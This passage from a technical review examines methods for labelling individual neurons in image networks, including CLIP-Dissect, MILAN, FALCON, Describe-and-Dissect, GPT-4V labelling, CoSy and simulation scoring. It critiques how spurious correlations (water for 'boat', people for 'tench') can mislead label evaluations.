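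The training words had no influence on the neurons that Ke and colleagues later labelled. As Vong and Lake (2026) explain in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, the image encoder first learned from the boy's video without any language. It then stayed frozen while the model learned words, except for a final step that converts its output for comparison with the utterances. The labelled neurons come before that step, so "apple", which is in the transcripts, influenced them no more than "rug", which is not.

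"Never named" also means only that a word is missing from the transcribed hours. Vong and Lake have since used speech recognition to transcribe about 500 hours of video from this boy and two other children, yielding about seven times as many utterances. The boy's parents may well have said "rug" elsewhere in his recordings or when the camera was off.

### Finding a neuron for "rug"

Ke and colleagues labelled the image encoder's neurons with CLIP-Dissect. They compiled the list of candidate labels from the vocabulary of the transcripts, the 30,000 most common English words, and the class names of the Konkle object dataset. The dataset's 3,406 pictures, in 200 classes, each show one object on a white background. They were also part of the probing dataset.

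The word "rug" therefore came from the researchers' list, and CLIP linked it to pictures of rugs. The infant model contributed only its activations.

Some of the labels are clearly wrong, and Ke and colleagues show several neurons whose labels don't match their exemplars. They also labelled the neurons in a copy of the network with random weights, and around 28% of the 200 class names turned up as labels, compared with slightly less than half in CVCL. So a neuron labelled "rug" is weak evidence that the network learned anything about rugs.

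Ke and colleagues list 80 classes that had a neuron, 31 with names in the transcripts and 49 with names outside that vocabulary. Some of the 49 are new only as strings. "Ceilingfan" and "golfball" count as outside the vocabulary, although "fan" and "ball" are inside it. "Rug", "stapler" and "calculator" are better examples of new concepts, but a fair count would also have to check for synonyms such as "carpet".

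### How NeuronClassifier works

To test the labels, Ke and colleagues turned single neurons into classifiers. Their method, NeuronClassifier, has three steps:

1. It collects all neurons labelled with the class and keeps the one whose activations best match CLIP's ratings for that word. Ke and colleagues show two neurons labelled "rug" on their conference poster, units 167 and 213 of the fourth layer, so the method sometimes has to choose.
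2. It runs each picture in the trial through the network and records the chosen neuron's activation, reduced to a single number, for example by averaging over the picture.
3. It selects the picture with the highest activation.

In symbols, if N is the set of neurons with the label, sim(k) is the match between neuron k and the word, and q is the activation, then

k* = the neuron k in N that maximises sim(k)

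x* = the picture x in the trial that maximises q(x) for neuron k*

In one illustration, the "rug" neuron returns 0.65, 0.23, 0.07 and 0.05 for four pictures, so the method selects the first. The method needs no further training, and because each trial uses only one neuron, it doesn't matter if some neurons have larger activations than others. But it can only choose which of several pictures matches a given word, so it can't name what is in a single picture.

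Each trial had one picture of the target class and three from other classes chosen at random, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The test used five trials per class and 406 pictures for the 200 classes. The averages include only classes for which the labelling had found a candidate neuron.

### Accuracy inside and outside the vocabulary

The figures below are percentages of correct choices among four pictures. "Word matching" is the original test, which uses the language encoder to compare the pictures with the word.

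| Network and method | Inside the vocabulary | Outside the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL, word matching | 36.2 | not possible |
| CVCL, one neuron | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| Infant video only, one neuron | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet network, one neuron | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| CLIP, one neuron | 91.6 | 88.7 |
| CLIP, word matching | 98.8 | 96.9 |

Ke and colleagues conclude that the infant model developed visual concepts beyond the words it was trained on. The results partly support this. Single neurons picked out objects absent from the transcripts about three times as often as guessing would, and almost as often as they picked out objects that the transcripts mention. We should expect this similarity because words never affected the neurons. This also explains why the network trained only on infant video did about as well. Ke and colleagues suggest that different training methods may give similar results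 on the same data, but the neurons in both networks had learned from video alone.

The rise from 36.2% to 79.5% for familiar words mostly reflects how weakly CVCL links words to pictures. Some words, including "desk" and "pizza", have only three training examples. *Objects Before Words* (2026) points out that the word-picture pairs are also noisy, because CVCL learns from one frame per utterance and the object may be hidden or surrounded by clutter in that frame. NeuronClassifier avoids this problem by using CLIP to connect the word with a neuron.

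Vong and colleagues had already found that the image encoder carries more information about objects than the word test reveals. On 64 Konkle classes, word matching was right 34.7% of the time, while a simple classifier they trained with labelled examples on the frozen encoder's output reached 90.7%. The NeuronClassifier results also show that a single neuron can carry much of this information, including for classes outside the vocabulary.

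Accuracy fell gradually as Ke and colleagues put more pictures in each trial. For classes in the vocabulary, they could use at most 31 pictures per trial, because only 31 of those classes had a neuron.

The table has no row for the network with random weights, which would be the most informative baseline. Chance is too weak a baseline because Ke and colleagues chose the neurons partly for their response to the Konkle pictures and then tested them on the same dataset. With thousands of neurons to choose from, some will match the rug pictures by luck. Running an untrained network through the same selection and trials would show how much of the 76.8% could be due to luck. Choosing the neuron using some of the rug pictures and testing it on others would remove the problem.

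Ke and colleagues also compared the ages at which people learn the words, using an online survey in which adults had estimated when they first understood each one. The average was 5.0 years for classes inside the vocabulary and 6.8 for those outside. Ke and colleagues take this as a sign that the network develops visual concepts before the corresponding words. But parents talking to a child under 25 months mostly use words that children learn early, so the words they leave out would have a higher average whatever the neurons responded to. It would be better to compare the outside classes that had a matching neuron with those that did not.

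### Early and late layers

Ke and colleagues compared CVCL's layers with those of CLIP and an ImageNet network in two ways, but they did not report accuracy layer by layer.

The first was centred kernel alignment, which is high when pictures that produce similar activations in one layer also do so in the other. On ImageNet pictures, CVCL's early layers resembled those of the larger networks, but its fourth and last layer had very little in common with any of theirs.

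They also ran Network Dissection and counted the distinct Broden concepts that each layer of CVCL and the ImageNet network detected. The early layers of both networks mostly had neurons for simple features such as colour, in similar numbers. CVCL's deeper layers detected fewer concepts than those of the ImageNet network, especially objects and scenes.

Ke and colleagues conclude that the infant model lacks the variety of high-level concepts found in the larger networks. The first comparison can't establish this, because a low score means only that the layers differ. The count is more direct evidence, but Broden was not compiled from what a toddler sees, so it may lack things common at a child's eye level.

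### Separating the rug from the room

A neuron can pass these trials without responding to the class itself. The water neuron from the first section, wrongly labeled "boat", would do better than CVCL's average. Suppose again that water appears in 95% of boat pictures and 5% of the rest. When the boat picture shows water, the neuron picks it in about 92.7% of trials, with ties broken at random. These cases add 0.95 × 0.927 ≈ 0.881 to its overall accuracy, and boat pictures without water add another 0.011, for a total of about 89%.

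We can also convert CVCL's 76.8% accuracy into a range for AUC. For a given picture of the target class, let u be the share of other pictures that activate the neuron less. The picture then activates the neuron more than one random alternative with probability u, and more than three with probability about u³. AUC is the average of u, and accuracy with four pictures is the average of u³. If the average of u³ is 0.768, the average of u lies between 0.768 and about 0.916 (the cube root of 0.768). The average AUC is therefore at most about 0.92, below the mislabelled water neuron's 0.95. Neither average measures how well the "rug" neuron did.

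Vong and colleagues found a mistake of this kind in CVCL. The boy's family said "hand" mainly when he was playing with sand, so the model learned to associate the word with sand. That error is in the link between words and pictures, but a neuron that learns from video alone could similarly confuse things that appear together, such as rugs and the floors and furniture around them. Ke and colleagues had no access to the training video, so they couldn't check whether it contained rugs or what surrounded them.

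The white backgrounds in the Konkle pictures rule out the simplest form of this explanation, because the pictures don't show the room around the object. But a neuron that responds to patterned floors may still respond more strongly to a rug than to a stapler, since a rug looks more like a floor. The object's colour, texture or outline could also produce the right choice. So could its size in the frame, because averaging over the picture favours large objects. Random alternatives rarely test any of these possibilities, because few of them resemble the correct object.

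To separate the object from its usual background, researchers would have to vary the two independently. They could paste the same rugs into different scenes and photograph the same scenes without rugs:

| Picture | Activation if the neuron responds to rugs | Activation if it responds to living-room floors |
|---|---|---|
| Rug on a living-room floor | high | high |
| Rug on a lawn | high | low |
| Living-room floor without a rug | low | high |
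| Lawn without a rug | low | low |

The second and third rows distinguish the two explanations. If the neuron needs both a rug and a floor, only the first picture will activate it strongly, and "rug" is too broad a label.

This experiment would still leave the rug's own colour, texture and shape as possible causes. To test these, researchers need a contrast set of towels, blankets and doormats on white backgrounds, matched to the rugs in colour, pattern and size. If the neuron responds as strongly to towels as to rugs, a phrase such as "flat patterned cloth", which was not on the list, would describe it better.

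## Free-form labels tested against similar concepts: the GPT-4V study

A candidate list written in advance is unlikely to include "flat patterned cloth". A free-form method could still produce that label, because a model writes it after seeing the neuron's exemplars. But the model will usually write something even if the exemplars have nothing in common, or if what they share has no effect on the neuron. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, therefore tested the labels they generated. They asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, what a neuron's exemplars had in common, then checked whether the neuron's activations distinguished that concept from similar ones. Three earlier methods had also produced labels by describing exemplars in words.

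### From exemplars to phrases

The first of these methods, MILAN, learned to describe neurons from descriptions written by people. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) took about 20,000 neurons from seven image networks and collected the 15 images that activated each one most, with the active regions highlighted. Three paid annotators per neuron described what the regions had in common. A captioning model trained on their answers could then describe neurons that nobody had annotated.

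Captioning models tend towards safe phrases that would fit many neurons. MILAN counters this by scoring each phrase d as

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe the exemplars E with d, p(d) is the probability that they would use d for any neuron at all, and λ is 0.2. The method generates 50 likely phrases and keeps the one with the highest score.

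Some results could not have come from the older lists. One label was "splashes of water", and Hernandez and colleagues note that neither Network Dissection nor Mu and Andreas's formulas had a clear equivalent for "splashes". They also describe a neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. The captioning model did worse on unfamiliar material. It called brass instruments "noodle dishes", and it captioned highlighted regions of a crowd as "athletes", which described the surroundings rather than the crowd.

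Human descriptions are a poor standard for judging such labels. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found that labeling every neuron "depictions" would match MILAN's human descriptions better than any method's labels did. They suspect the annotators disagreed so much that a vague word matched their descriptions best.

There is better evidence for MILAN in an experiment that changed the network. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures half of which had the correct class name written in the corner, and tested it on pictures with random names there. Its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. MILAN's labels for 300 of the 1,024 units examined mentioned text, words or letters. Deleting just 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, whereas deleting units without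 regard to their labels gained less than one. So the labels did pick out units that the network used to read the names, at least as a group. (The researchers used the misleading pictures to decide when to stop deleting. Without that help, the gain was 3.1 points.)

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALCON, a method that draws its words from internet captions. FALCON crops each exemplar to its active region, uses CLIP to find the five closest captions in a collection of about 400 million, and ranks the words in them. It therefore chooses from a very long candidate list and is not strictly a free-form method.

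FALCON also used an early kind of contrast set. One neuron's exemplars showed komondors (white dogs with corded coats), and the two highest-ranked words were "white" and "dog". FALCON then looked for pictures that activated the layer's other neurons much as the exemplars did but hardly activated this one. "White" and "dog" also described those pictures, so FALCON dropped them and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

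FALCON labels only a minority of neurons. It needs more than ten pictures that strongly activate a neuron, and roughly 20% of the neurons met that condition. This requirement also kept *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for labelling methods, from testing FALCON on randomly chosen neurons. Some of the neurons that qualified were activated by pictures with no visible connection, such as mushrooms and water towers. Kalibhat and colleagues had more success with pictures that activated two neurons at once.

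### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues wanted free-form labels without having to train a model on human descriptions. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, uses existing models throughout:

1. It adds crops of the most active regions to the probing dataset, so that the exemplars can include both whole scenes and details.
2. A captioning model describes each exemplar separately, and GPT-3.5 Turbo summarises the captions into five candidate labels.
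3. An image generator draws ten pictures for each candidate. The method runs them through the network and favours the candidate whose pictures activate the neuron most, provided that they also resemble the exemplars according to CLIP.

Bai and colleagues argue that new pictures can expose a correlation that exists only in the probing dataset. This works if the generator doesn't reproduce the correlation. But a generator asked for a boat will probably draw one on water, and the water neuron from the earlier examples will respond to it. The step also only ranks the five candidate labels against one another, so "boat" may well win if none of them mentions water.

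In a large comparison, people clearly preferred the new labels. Bai and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 hidden neurons from an ImageNet network and a scene-recognition network, and three people judged the labels for each one. The raters saw ten exemplars and four labels, scored every label from 1 to 5, and picked the best.

| Method | ImageNet network: mean rating | Chosen as best | Scene network: mean rating | Chosen as best |
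|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% | 3.33 | 12.6% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% | 3.14 | 13.3% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% | 3.52 | 19.4% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% | 4.14 | 54.7% |

The raters saw only exemplars, so they would have rated a label like "boat" very highly. Describe-and-Dissect had also selected those exemplars, which may have helped it a little. Most of its advantage came from writing the labels, since the generated pictures in step 3 raised the average rating only from 3.84 to 3.97 in a separate trial on 200 neurons.

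Bai and colleagues also applied the method to networks that classify land in overhead images. In the first network, they removed neurons whose label resembled no other neuron's, then retrained the final classifier. Removing 59% of one layer this way gave an accuracy of 72.0%, compared with 71.6% for the intact network and 70.0% after removing neurons at random. They take this as a sign that neurons with interpretable labels matter more. The differences are small, as they acknowledge, because the retrained classifier could make up for much of the loss.

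The results for the second network, trained on satellite pictures, are more dramatic and harder to interpret. About 42% of the neurons in one late layer had labels to do with fishing, and removing them left accuracy at 95.26% overall and unchanged for each of the ten classes. Another 30% were labelled "pink" or "purple". Without those neurons, accuracy fell to 24.33%, and the network no longer recognised any forests, pastures or residential areas. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a spurious correlation with these colours.

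Removing a neuron tests whether the network depends on it, not whether its label is right. The probing dataset mixed satellite pictures with ImageNet and Broden, which are full of ordinary photographs. A neuron might get the label "fishing" from photographs unrelated to the network's task and stay inactive on every satellite picture, which would explain why removing it made no difference. Similarly, "pink" could describe a neuron's response to photographs of, say, flowers, while on satellite pictures the neuron responds to the texture of a forest. Relabelling the neurons using only satellite pictures would help to settle this, as would changing the colours in those pictures and measuring the activations.

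### Asking GPT-4V for the common concept

Describe-and-Dissect captions each exemplar separately, so a feature that no caption mentions is lost before GPT-3.5 looks for similarities. Hoang and colleagues instead show GPT-4V the exemplars together. They take the 50 images that activate a neuron most, keep 36, and shrink them to fit in a single grid image. They then ask GPT-4V to name the visual concept the images share. The prompt includes examples of bad answers from earlier trials, because the model sometimes wrote that the image showed "a variety of objects in different settings".

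The method selects the 36 pictures in a way meant to handle polysemantic neurons. It picks the group of 36 in which the largest distance between any two pictures' CLIP embeddings is as small as possible. Without this step, GPT-4V tended to refuse to answer when it couldn't find a single common concept.

The drawback is that the label describes only part of what activates the neuron. If 36 of the exemplars show cats and 14 show cars, the filter removes the cars and the label will be "cats". The label also depends on how CLIP measures similarity. A neuron for vertical rails might have exemplars of cradles, fire escapes and buses, which CLIP is likely to place far apart. The filter would favour whichever kinds of object CLIP places close together, and GPT-4V would be less likely to identify the rails as the common element.

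### What 99 out of 100 measures

Hoang and colleagues first tested the method on 100 output neurons, the first 100 in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using ImageNet's validation images as the probing dataset. The method produced interpretable concepts for 99 of them, compared with 11 for FALCON.

These figures measure how many neurons each method labels, correctly or not. FALCON skips neurons that fail its threshold, and Kalibhat and colleagues had already reported that it could explain less than 20% of individual neurons. Most of the gap therefore comes from how often each method attempts a label.

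The quality of the labels is easier to judge from the examples that Hoang and colleagues print:

| ImageNet class | GPT-4V's label |
|---|---|
| goldfish | goldfish |
| great white shark | sharks |
| tiger shark | sharks |
| hammerhead | sharks |
| electric ray | spotted creatures |
| cock | red combs on chickens |
| ostrich | flightless birds with long necks |
| harvestman | spiders |

Hoang and colleagues describe the labels as naming the exact class, a broader class or a related concept. All three kinds count as interpretable, but they wouldn't be equally useful to someone who didn't know the class names. Three neurons share the label "sharks", although the network uses them to tell three kinds of shark apart. The label "spiders" is wrong for the harvestman class, since a harvestman is a long-legged relative of spiders, not a spider. FALCON did better here, because its top three words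 included "harvestman", along with "people" and "person".

The method added more for hidden neurons. Hoang and colleagues labelled 512 neurons in the last layer of a CLIP image encoder, using a million pictures from the internet. MILAN had called 168 of them "text". GPT-4V gave these neurons a variety of more specific labels, often the particular word a neuron seemed to respond to, and in one case text from video games. The word "text" appeared about 50 times in GPT-4V's 512 labels, compared with more than 175 times in MILAN's.

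A larger vocabulary is welcome, but invented details would also enlarge it. If a neuron responds to all printed words and its exemplars happen to come from video games, "text" is a better label than one that mentions video games. One could test this by showing the neuron different words in the same kind of lettering, and then the same word in different lettering.

### Testing a label against its siblings

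Hoang and colleagues tested their labels with new pictures, half showing the concept and half showing closely related concepts. They give the example of a neuron that responds to golden retrievers but is labeled "pembroke", a breed of corgi. Pictures of other breeds make a harder test than random pictures. If the only dogs were in the pembroke pictures, those would still activate the neuron more than pictures of other animals, and the mistake would go unnoticed.

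The language model LLaMA 2 generates the related concepts. It first produces a broader category for the label, then five other members of that category, which linguists call co-hyponyms and this report calls siblings. For each sibling, LLaMA 2 writes two pairs of captions. One caption in each pair must include the labelled concept and leave out the sibling, and the other must do the reverse. An image generator produces five pictures per caption, which gives 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without it.

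The score is the share of the 2,500 possible pairs in which the picture with the concept activates the neuron more. This is AUC, except that ties count as zero instead of half.

One CLIP neuron had the label "nfl team merchandise" (the NFL is the main American football league). The label's siblings included "tennis team merchandise". It scored 0.984, so the NFL picture activated the neuron more in 2,460 of the 2,500 pairs.

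This is good evidence against "sports merchandise" as the correct label, because tennis outfits would then activate the neuron about as much. But the pictures differ in the objects they show as well as in the sport. The NFL captions describe a football helmet, or a fan's collection with a jersey, hat and scarf, whereas the tennis caption describes a player wearing an outfit with a team logo. A neuron that responds to football helmets, to the letters "NFL" or to American football in general could also score highly. Comparing NFL jerseys with college football jerseys would test the "NFL" part of the label, and pictures of a match would test whether the neuron responds only to merchandise.

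The language model can also choose poor siblings. For "red sedans", it tended to name "cars" as the broader category, when the useful comparison was with sedans of other colours. For "lines", it might suggest "rectangles", which contain lines, so a neuron that correctly detects lines would lose points. Hoang and colleagues reduced both problems by putting worked examples in the prompt.

Testing against siblings is better at exposing a label that is too narrow than one that is too broad. The "sharks" label for the hammerhead neuron could score well against dolphins and rays, since any shark probably resembles a hammerhead more than a dolphin does. Researchers would discover that the label is too broad only if they compared different sharks with one another.

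Hoang and colleagues suggest using the score to guide a new label, and Zaigrajew and colleagues later built LINE around such a loop of scoring and relabeling. The pictures in the contrast set determine which labeling errors the loop can correct.

### Boats, cars and empty lakes

The water neuron shows why a contrast set of siblings is not enough. "Car" is a natural sibling of "boat", since both are vehicles. If the contrast set shows cars on roads, and water appears in 5% of those pictures and 95% of the boat pictures, "boat" still scores 0.95. Its score drops to 0.475 only against the pictures of lakes and beaches without boats.

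The first score would change if the language model generated a sibling that is also found on water. With water in 95% of jet-ski pictures, "boat" scores 0.5 against "jet ski". But if the other four siblings are cars, trains, bicycles and lorries, each with water in 5% of pictures, the overall score is (4 × 0.95 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.86, which most people would accept for a label.

A label can also be too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to all vehicles but is labeled "boat". Images of cars would reveal the mistake, but images of empty lakes would not, because they contain no vehicles.

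| What the neuron responds to | "Boat" against cars on roads | "Boat" against water without boats |
|---|---|---|
| Boats | 1 | 1 |
| Water | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| All vehicles | 0.5 | 1 |

Siblings test whether the label is specific enough. Matched contexts, which are pictures with the usual surroundings but without the labelled object, test whether the neuron responds to a correlated feature. It is better to report the two scores separately. If half the contrast set were cars and half were empty lakes, the water neuron would score about 0.71 and the vehicle neuron 0.75, and we couldn't tell from those scores which mistake we had made.

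These figures count ties as half. Under the stricter formula that Hoang and colleagues use, "boat" would score 0.9025 against cars and 0 against empty lakes for the water neuron.

The captions in the GPT-4V study must exclude the similar concept but don't have to keep the same surroundings, so the language model may put the boat on a lake and the car on a road. A small change to the prompt, asking for the same scene without the object, could add matched contexts. The generator would then have to leave the object out, and a person or another model would have to check that it did.

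Researchers have built matched pictures to study whole classifiers, and the same kind of picture could test a single neuron. *Noise or Signal* (2020) separated objects from their backgrounds in a subset of ImageNet, and found that standard networks needed the background to classify 35% of the test pictures correctly.

FALCON's contrast set might also show that "boat" is the wrong label for the water neuron. The set contains pictures that produce similar activations in the layer's other neurons but leave this one inactive. If the probing dataset includes boats on trailers, and the other neurons respond to boats even without water, FALCON could find those pictures and discard "boat" because it fits them.

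### People holding fish

The first output neuron of ResNet50 stands for the tench, a freshwater fish. GPT-4V labelled it "people holding fish".

A benchmark that compares labels with class names would score this label as at least partly wrong. But the class name only describes what training rewarded the neuron for detecting. If the network uses people as a clue, the label contains information that the class name does not.

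The label isn't evidence that the network uses people to recognise tench. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures of each class, and the method starts with the neuron's top 50 pictures. If the network is accurate, these are mostly the 50 pictures of tench. GPT-4V is describing how people photograph tench, and it would give much the same answer for any accurate classifier, even one that made no use of the people in the pictures. The CLIP filter may exaggerate the pattern, because it favours the most similar pictures and may drop the few that show a tench by itself.

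People tend to photograph tench as trophies. *Image Captions are Natural Prompts for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) gives five automatic captions for pictures from the tench class, and four describe a man holding a fish.

Tests on other ImageNet networks suggest that they learn to use the people:

- *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (2021) used a method called TCAV, which measures how the score for a class changes as a layer's activations move towards a concept. In a ResNet-101 network, "human face" was highly relevant to "tench".
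- *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) made small changes to pictures so that a classifier would become more confident that they showed a tench. Human hands or faces appeared in some of them.
- The blog AI Weirdness describes a network at the University of Tübingen whose most important pixels for "tench" showed human fingers against a green background.

ResNet50 learned from the same collection of photographs, so it has probably learned the same clue. If so, the label reflects a real correlation but may still describe the neuron badly. Taken literally, the label implies that the neuron responds strongly to a person holding any fish and weakly to a tench in a pond. Both implications could be false even if hands raise the activation.

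Sibling concepts wouldn't decide the matter. Natural siblings of "people holding fish" are people holding dogs or tools. A neuron that responded only to the fish would pass that test easily, since even the wrong kind of fish looks more like a tench than a dog does. Researchers would need to vary the fish and the person separately, for example with the gar, a long-snouted fish that is also an ImageNet class:

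| Picture | If the neuron responds only to tench | If it responds to people holding fish | If the fish and the person both add to the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person holding a tench | high | high | high |
| Tench in a pond | high | low | medium |
| Person holding a gar | low | high | medium |
| Gar in a river | low | low | low |
| Person with empty hands | low | low | medium |

If the last column turned out to be right, a better label would be "tench, especially when someone is holding it".

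*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2023) provides terms for the possible outcomes. A feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with the class object but can also occur without it. It is spurious if the classifier uses it, and harmful if it can trigger the class by itself. People are clearly correlated with tench, and the tests on other networks suggest that they are a spurious feature. They would be harmful if a picture with a person and no tench could make the network predict "tench".

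Neuhaus and colleagues looked for harmful features by searching for real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. Four ImageNet networks classified photographs of bird feeders with no hummingbird present as hummingbirds. The researchers collected 75 such pictures for each of 100 classes, including tench. Two people checked every picture to make sure the object was missing.

The dataset shows that these mistakes happen, but not how often, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the pictures from those that at least two of their four classifiers had already assigned to the class. For each of three classes, they also collected ten photographs without consulting a network. One of their classifiers, a ResNet50 with special training, classified six of the ten bird feeder photographs as hummingbirds. Tench was not one of the three classes, but the same procedure would work for it. One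 could gather photographs of anglers with other fish, or with none, and record how strongly each photograph activates the neuron.

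## How label scores can mislead: CoSy and the sanity checks

A researcher could collect photographs of anglers to test one neuron's label, but couldn't do the same for every label in a network with thousands of neurons. *CoSy*, a benchmark that Kopf, Bommer and colleagues published in 2024, uses an image generator to make the test pictures, so researchers can score almost any label they can put into words. But the generator may draw the correlated feature along with the concept, and later work found that neither of the benchmark's two scores falls reliably when a label is too narrow.

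### Scoring a label with generated pictures

CoSy (short for "concept synthesis") has three steps:

1. An image generator draws a set of pictures of the label, 50 in most of the experiments. The usual prompt is "realistic photo of a close up of", followed by the label.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, such as ImageNet's validation images. The benchmark records the neuron's activation for each picture, averaged over the picture.
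3. Two scores compare the activations on the generated pictures with those on the control set.

Call the activations on the m generated pictures b₁, …, bₘ and those on the n control pictures a₁, …, aₙ. The scores are

AUC = (number of pairs with aᵢ < bⱼ) / (m × n)

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / (standard deviation of a)

AUC depends only on which picture in each pair has the higher activation, whereas the mean activation difference (MAD) also reflects how much higher it is. A MAD of 3 means that the neuron's average activation is higher on the generated pictures than on the control pictures by three standard deviations of the control activations.

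The main advantage is that nobody has to annotate anything. An image generator can probably draw concepts that were not annotated for Broden, such as vertical rails, and concepts that appear in none of the probing pictures.

Kopf and colleagues checked the scores on 50 output neurons from each of four ImageNet networks. The correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for a random class. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct names and close to 0 for random ones. The generated pictures activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of the same class did, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. In a smaller test with six classes, changing the generator's random seed made almost no difference to the AUC.

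These results show that CoSy can distinguish a correct label from an unrelated one. That is an easy test, because a labelling method's wrong labels are likely to be related to the correct one, such as "boat" for a neuron that responds to water.

Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on 50 hidden neurons from each of six networks. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT's labels had an average AUC of 0.96 and CLIP-Dissect's 0.95, while MILAN's had 0.44, which is no better than chance. MILAN's average was at most 0.65 in every network.

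Two things complicate this ranking of the methods. INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, so it has an advantage when AUC is the score. MILAN often writes labels such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which an image generator may be unable to draw, so a low score can mean that either the label or the generated images are wrong. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a good label should be easy for people to understand, so difficulty with abstract labels also counts against the labels. That seems too harsh for early layers, where "white areas" may be exactly right and all the tested methods tended to score lower.

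### Boats that come with water

Because image generators tend to draw boats on water, CoSy can miss the mistake in labelling the water neuron "boat". If water appears in 95% of the generated boat pictures and 5% of the control pictures, and the neuron again returns only 1 or 0, the label has

MAD = (0.95 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.1

Its AUC is 0.95 if ties count as half, or 0.90 under CoSy's formula, which counts them as zero. CLIP-Dissect's labels for a ResNet18 averaged 3.85 on MAD and 0.93 on AUC, so someone reading these scores would have no reason to suspect that "boat" is wrong. The new pictures contain the same correlation as the photographs that led to the wrong label.

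The way Kopf and colleagues chose their prompt may encourage this. They tried five prompts with two generators and kept the combination whose pictures were most similar to real photographs of the same class, according to CLIP. If most real photographs of boats show water, generated pictures with water will be more similar to them. Asking for a close-up should reduce the background, though a close-up of a boat can still include water.

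A prompt for boats in a dry shed would expose the mistake. If the generator drew no water, every generated picture would give an activation of 0, and MAD would fall to about −0.23. But someone has to think of that prompt and check that the pictures contain no water.

### Predicting activations over a whole dataset

Simulation scoring tests a label on existing pictures. Oikarinen and Weng applied it to vision in 2024, and Oikarinen and colleagues describe how it works. An image-text model called SigLIP estimates how likely it is that the label applies to each picture in a dataset. These estimates serve as predicted activations, and the score is their correlation with the real ones:

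score = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (σₐ σ꜀)

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation on picture i, cᵢ is SigLIP's estimate for the same picture, ā and c̄ are their averages, and σₐ and σ꜀ are their standard deviations.

The score depends on every picture in the dataset that activates the neuron, whether or not it fits the label. Suppose that 1% of the pictures show a boat, that water appears in 95% of those and 5% of the rest, and that SigLIP recognises boats perfectly. For the water neuron, "boat" has a correlation of only 0.38, even though its AUC is 0.95. The correlation is low because most of the pictures that activate the neuron show water without a boat. "Water" would score 1 if SigLIP recognised water equally well.

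SigLIP's mistakes can change this result. If it gives empty harbours a high probability of containing a boat, the correlation for "boat" will rise. Oikarinen and colleagues compared SigLIP's estimates with the correct annotations for 1,400 units of an ImageNet network, 400 of which represented broader categories such as groups of classes. They measured how reliably the correlation ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.94 with the correct annotations and 0.70 with SigLIP's estimates.

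### One framework for eighteen scores

CoSy and simulation scoring look very different, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that both compare two lists of numbers. One list, a, contains the neuron's activation on each input. The other, c, records whether the concept is present in each input, or how likely it is to be. They describe the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies in this form, along with some standard statistical measures that none of those studies had used. An evaluation then comes down to four choices:

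- the formula that compares the two lists
- the source of c, such as human annotations, another model or the prompts of an image generator
- the size of the pieces that get a score, such as whole pictures, pixels or words
- the probing dataset, which should not contain the inputs used to write the label

In CoSy, c is 1 for every generated picture and 0 for every control picture. When people judge from exemplars whether a label fits, c comes from their answers, and the formula gives the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues call this share "recall". They use "precision" for the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron strongly. Some other researchers swap the two names.

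The framework cannot separate two labels that always apply to the same pictures. If every picture of water in a dataset shows a boat, and every picture of a boat shows water, then "boat" and "water" have the same list c. Any formula that uses only a and c must give them the same score. To separate the two labels, researchers need pictures that show one without the other.

### Deleting and adding labels

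Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores with two tests. Both start from a list c for the correct concept and then damage it:

- In the missing-labels test, they delete each positive entry in c with probability one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they mark randomly chosen inputs as containing the concept until there are about twice as many positive entries. This imitates a label that is too broad.

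The score should fall in both cases. A score that doesn't fall cannot tell the correct label from a much worse one.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 pictures show dogs, and a neuron returns 1 for those 10 and 0 for the rest. Deleting half the "dog" labels leaves five pictures labeled "dog". The label "poodle" would mark the same five if those dogs were the only poodles. Adding labels marks ten pictures without dogs as "dog".

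| Score | Correct labels | Half deleted | Ten wrong ones added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.75 |
| Difference in mean activation | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

Precision doesn't change when half the correct labels disappear, because the five pictures that are still labelled all activate the neuron. AUC barely changes either. The five dogs without a label now count as pictures without the concept, but they are only five of 9,995 such pictures. Comparing a labelled dog with an unlabelled one gives a tie, which loses half a point, and this happens in only one of every 1,999 comparisons.

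When half the labels are missing, the AUC of a perfect neuron like this one falls by γ / (2(2 − γ)), where γ is the share of pictures that contain the concept. This fall is hard to see only when the concept is rare. With dogs in half the pictures, it would be about 0.17.

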